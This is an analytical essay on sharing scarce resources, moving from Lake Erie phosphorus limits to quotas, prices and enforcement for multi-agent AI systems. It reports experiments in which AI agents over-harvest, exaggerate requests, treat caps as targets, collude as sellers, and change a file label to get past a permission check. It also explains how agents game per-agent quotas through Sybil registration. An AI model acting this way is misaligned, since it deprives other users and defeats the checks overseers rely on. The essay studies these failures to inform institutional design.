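In 2016 the United States and Canada adopted a target of 40 per cent less phosphorus for much of Lake Erie. For the lake's western basin, researchers worked backwards from a goal of blooms no worse than the mild ones of 2004 and 2012 in nine years out of ten. Their models linked the size of a bloom to the phosphorus that the Maumee River carries between March and July. The resulting limit is 860 tonnes each spring, compared with about 1,430 in 2008, with a separate limit of 186 tonnes for dissolved phosphorus. Ohio, Michigan and Ontario had promised in 2015 to cut phosphorus by 40 per cent by 2025.

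Diffuse sources, mostly farmland, supply nearly nine-tenths of the Maumee's phosphorus. If permitted sources supply the other tenth, closing all of them would achieve only a quarter of the required cut, and diffuse sources would still have to cut their phosphorus by a third. If permitted sources change nothing, diffuse sources would have to cut theirs by 44 per cent.

The EPA approved Ohio's total maximum daily load for the river in September 2023, after years of litigation. The plan relies mainly on voluntary measures for farmland, including a state programme that has paid farmers for better practices since 2019. Large livestock operations count as point sources, but the law treats manure that rain washes off their fields as ordinary farm runoff if it was spread properly. Ohio can't set limits for the parts of the watershed in Indiana and Michigan. The plan allocates total phosphorus but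 has no separate allocation for dissolved phosphorus, which caused the lake's relapse. In 2024, Toledo, the surrounding county and an environmental group sued the EPA over its approval of the plan.

The region missed its 2025 deadline. The river's load can drop below the limit in a dry spring, as it did in 2012, so a single good year is weak evidence of progress. It is too early to judge the 2023 plan, but Ohio was already using voluntary measures before then, and they hadn't come close to a 40 per cent reduction.

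### Dividing the energy reserve

The same calculation is simpler for Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' reserve, because four agents make all the withdrawals. Each seeks to withdraw 2.75 kWh a night, or 11.0 kWh in total. The reserve renews by at most 9.17 kWh a night, so an equal share is 2.29 kWh. A 10 per cent margin lowers the total allowed to 8.25 kWh and each share to 2.06 kWh, so each agent has to switch off 0.69 kWh of its 3 kWh of flexible demand.

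The margin is small but makes the reserve much better able to recover from shocks. At 9.17, the reserve is exactly at its tipping point, and any drop below 30 kWh starts a decline. At 8.25, it settles at 39.5 kWh and recovers from any shock that leaves it above 20.5 kWh. The margin would also cover the loss of a tenth of the reserve's capacity through wear, but that would use up the whole margin.

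Equal shares are less satisfactory if the agents' needs differ. Suppose they want 1.5, 2, 3 and 4.5 kWh, which still adds up to 11. Here is what each receives from the 8.25 under three rules:

| Wanted | Equal cap | Same fraction of every request | Equal cap, unused shares passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.06 | 2.25 | 2.38 |
| 4.5 | 2.06 | 3.38 | 2.38 |
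| Left over | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

Under the middle rule, an agent can get more by exaggerating its request. If the last agent asks for 9 kWh instead of 4.5, it receives 4.8, and every other agent's share shrinks by 29 per cent. Under the rule on the right, the last agent still receives 2.38 kWh if it asks for 9, but this is true even if it needs the extra electricity for a hospital. Giving more to agents that need more requires somebody who can check the need. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes such a check for research agents, which would apply for computing power through calls, review and grants while a human governs the allocation.

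A price can replace some of that checking. Suppose switching off a kilowatt-hour costs two of the original agents 1 cent and the other two 5 cents. Equal cuts of 0.69 kWh cost the group 8.25 cents. If the reserve charges 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the first two prefer to switch off, and can make the whole cut for 2.75 cents. The operator would have to find the right price by trial and stop the two from cutting more than necessary. One risk is that rich agents will buy everything. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents with private deadlines and credit budgets negotiated for time on one shared machine, and an agent with a larger starting budget won early but not late. That is mildly reassuring, but an early advantage is enough to do damage if the other agents' deadlines are close.

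None of these rules helps if the total is too small for everyone to survive. The hardest fishing game in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* ends with a sustainable catch of 28 tonnes for five agents that need 7 each. If they split it equally, each gets 5.6 tonnes and all five eventually starve, but four agents could survive on 7 each. Letting the agents write and vote on their own laws raised the share of runs that ended without starvation only from 0 to 2.5 per cent. Also giving them a shared treasury of 100 units at the start raised it to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. When fish were plentiful, letting agents make their own laws appeared to help more, raising the share from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

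### When another agent arrives

If a fifth agent joins the energy reserve and also takes 2.06 kWh, the total rises to 10.3 kWh and the reserve starts to drain, even though all five agents are within their limits. The operator could reduce each agent's share to 1.65 kWh, or could have set aside a share for growth from the start. The operator could also make the newcomer buy a share from an existing agent, which protects the reserve but favours the agents that joined first.

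Newcomers may also ignore a limit that the others worked out among themselves. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the original GovSim study, let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth instructed to maximise its own profit. The survival rate was 33.3 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent in ordinary groups. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less. If the limit were written down, they would at least not have to explain it to each newcomer.

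### Telling agents their share

Piatti and colleagues also tested a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody did that?" They added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the shared resource would shrink the following month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by 4 months out of a possible 12. They call this universalisation, but the sentence also gives each agent a number it would otherwise have to work out, so the improvement may owe as much to being given that number as to the moral reasoning.

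*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with only a few runs per model. With the sentence, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini went from lasting 1 month to lasting the full 12. Two Llama 2 models collapsed after 1 month with or without it, while GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months either way. A known limit can also prevent underuse. GPT-4o survived with or without the sentence, but adding it raised each agent's average catch over the year from 71 to 116 tonnes, out of a sustainable 120.

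These models are old, and current ones can easily divide 50 tonnes by five, but an agent has to know the total first. The agents in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study ran on much newer models, but they were never told the level at which renewal peaks. Nobody has tested whether they would have kept to a stated share of 2.06 kWh, though the experiment would take few resources.

An agent that is told its limit may treat that limit as a target. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had four agents request shares of 100 units of computing power. The system capped every request at 30, and the agents could see the cap in one of the two conditions compared. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise total welfare, requests for exactly 30 rose from 2 in 256 when the cap was hidden to 16 in 256 when it was visible. A short instruction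 to request only what the task needed reduced these requests to zero.

Without a cap, one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, used the shared capacity less efficiently when its agents were told to maximise everybody's welfare (82.5 per cent) than when they were told to pursue their own payoff (99.7 per cent). This happened because some of the agents told to maximise welfare reasoned that the common good justified asking for much more than their own task needed. A hidden cap raised the efficiency of the welfare-maximising group to 95.8 per cent, and a congestion price raised it to 96.8 per cent. Abdullah X found the pattern after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis. The game lasted only one round, so we can't tell from it what happens to a resource that wears out.

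### Enforcement

Agents may break a stated limit when they gain by doing so. In an experiment that accompanies the *Institutional AI* framework, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a simulated market in which sellers tend to collude by dividing the trade among themselves: one with no rules, one with a written prohibition in the prompt, and one with public rules, enforcement and a permanent log. The version with enforcement had less collusion than either of the others. Huang and colleagues likewise found that agents often ignored warnings and appeals to fairness when nothing in the environment enforced them. In Pierucci and colleagues' general framework, enforced public rules define who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized and how evidence is reviewed.

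Prompts don't always fail. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, an agent had to keep a restricted file inside its own organisation although an outside specialist offered a better result. With a detailed written rule, agents neither broke the restriction nor tried to in 384 episodes. A program that checked each action against the file's original permission also prevented all violations, but it had to block attempts in 51 episodes. A similar program that checked the file's current label instead let 22 violations through, because agents could change the label first. For a quota, the equivalent mistake would be to rely on each agent's own count of what it has used.

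Whoever enforces the rules also has to be honest. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of agents that reported and punished crimes. In one version, the organisation hosting the system cheated. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own agents and all 55 of its false reports against innocent ones. When proof was honest and certain, punishment reduced crime among the other agents but not by the main offender, which had instructions to offend. The experiments used a single model, so they are better evidence that such failures can happen than of how common they are.

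Ostrom found that communities with lasting commons usually start with mild penalties and increase them for repeated offences. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) adapts this to agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, with warnings first, then rate limits, suspension and finally a ban. A faulty agent can also go into quarantine until its operator repairs it. Some agents have no memory of earlier sessions, so they can't learn from a penalty, but a rate limit still contains the damage and alerts the operator to the problem.

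Truong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, argue that researchers should test models together with the rules that govern them. They propose repeated experiments on groups of agents that share resources such as computing power, varying the resource, the mix of agents, the method of enforcement and the ways to repair a breakdown. They want sanctions to be proportionate and reversible, and stress that they aren't calling for more punishment. This research agenda has no results so far, but it addresses a gap. Most of the experiments above tested rule changes on only one kind of task, so they don't show whether a sanction that stops sellers from colluding would also protect an energy reserve.

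### Many identities and idle shares

If every agent gets an equal share, operators can get more by registering more agents. If one of the four energy users registers as ten, there are 13 shares of 0.63 kWh, and that user gets 6.3 of the 8.25 kWh. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Registering extra agents need not be dishonest, since a company may have good reasons to split one job among ten agents.

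The usual solution is to give each company or paying account a share and let it divide that share among its agents. This works where somebody can verify who is behind an account. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems under one organisation, systems whose members accept common rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. A quota is easy to enforce in the first and possible in the second, but on the open internet each service can usually protect only itself. Prices are harder to evade, because ten agents that buy one kilowatt-hour each pay the same total as one agent that buys ten. However, any free allowance per agent would again let an owner get more by running more agents.

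Fixed quotas can also waste capacity. With a limit of six requests a minute per agent, half of the overloaded service's capacity would go unused whenever only 500 of its thousand agents were working. The owner could lend unused shares to busy agents for a minute at a time, as the right-hand column of the table shows for energy, and take them back when the idle agents resume work.

The owner could also set the limit higher, but would then have to stagger the agents' starting times. If each agent works half the time, independently of the rest, about 500 are working at any moment, with a standard deviation of 16. The original limit of ten would then be quite safe, because an overload requires more than 600 agents working at once, over six standard deviations above the average. But copies of one model on similar schedules aren't independent. If all thousand start work on the hour, 10,000 requests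 arrive in the first minute.
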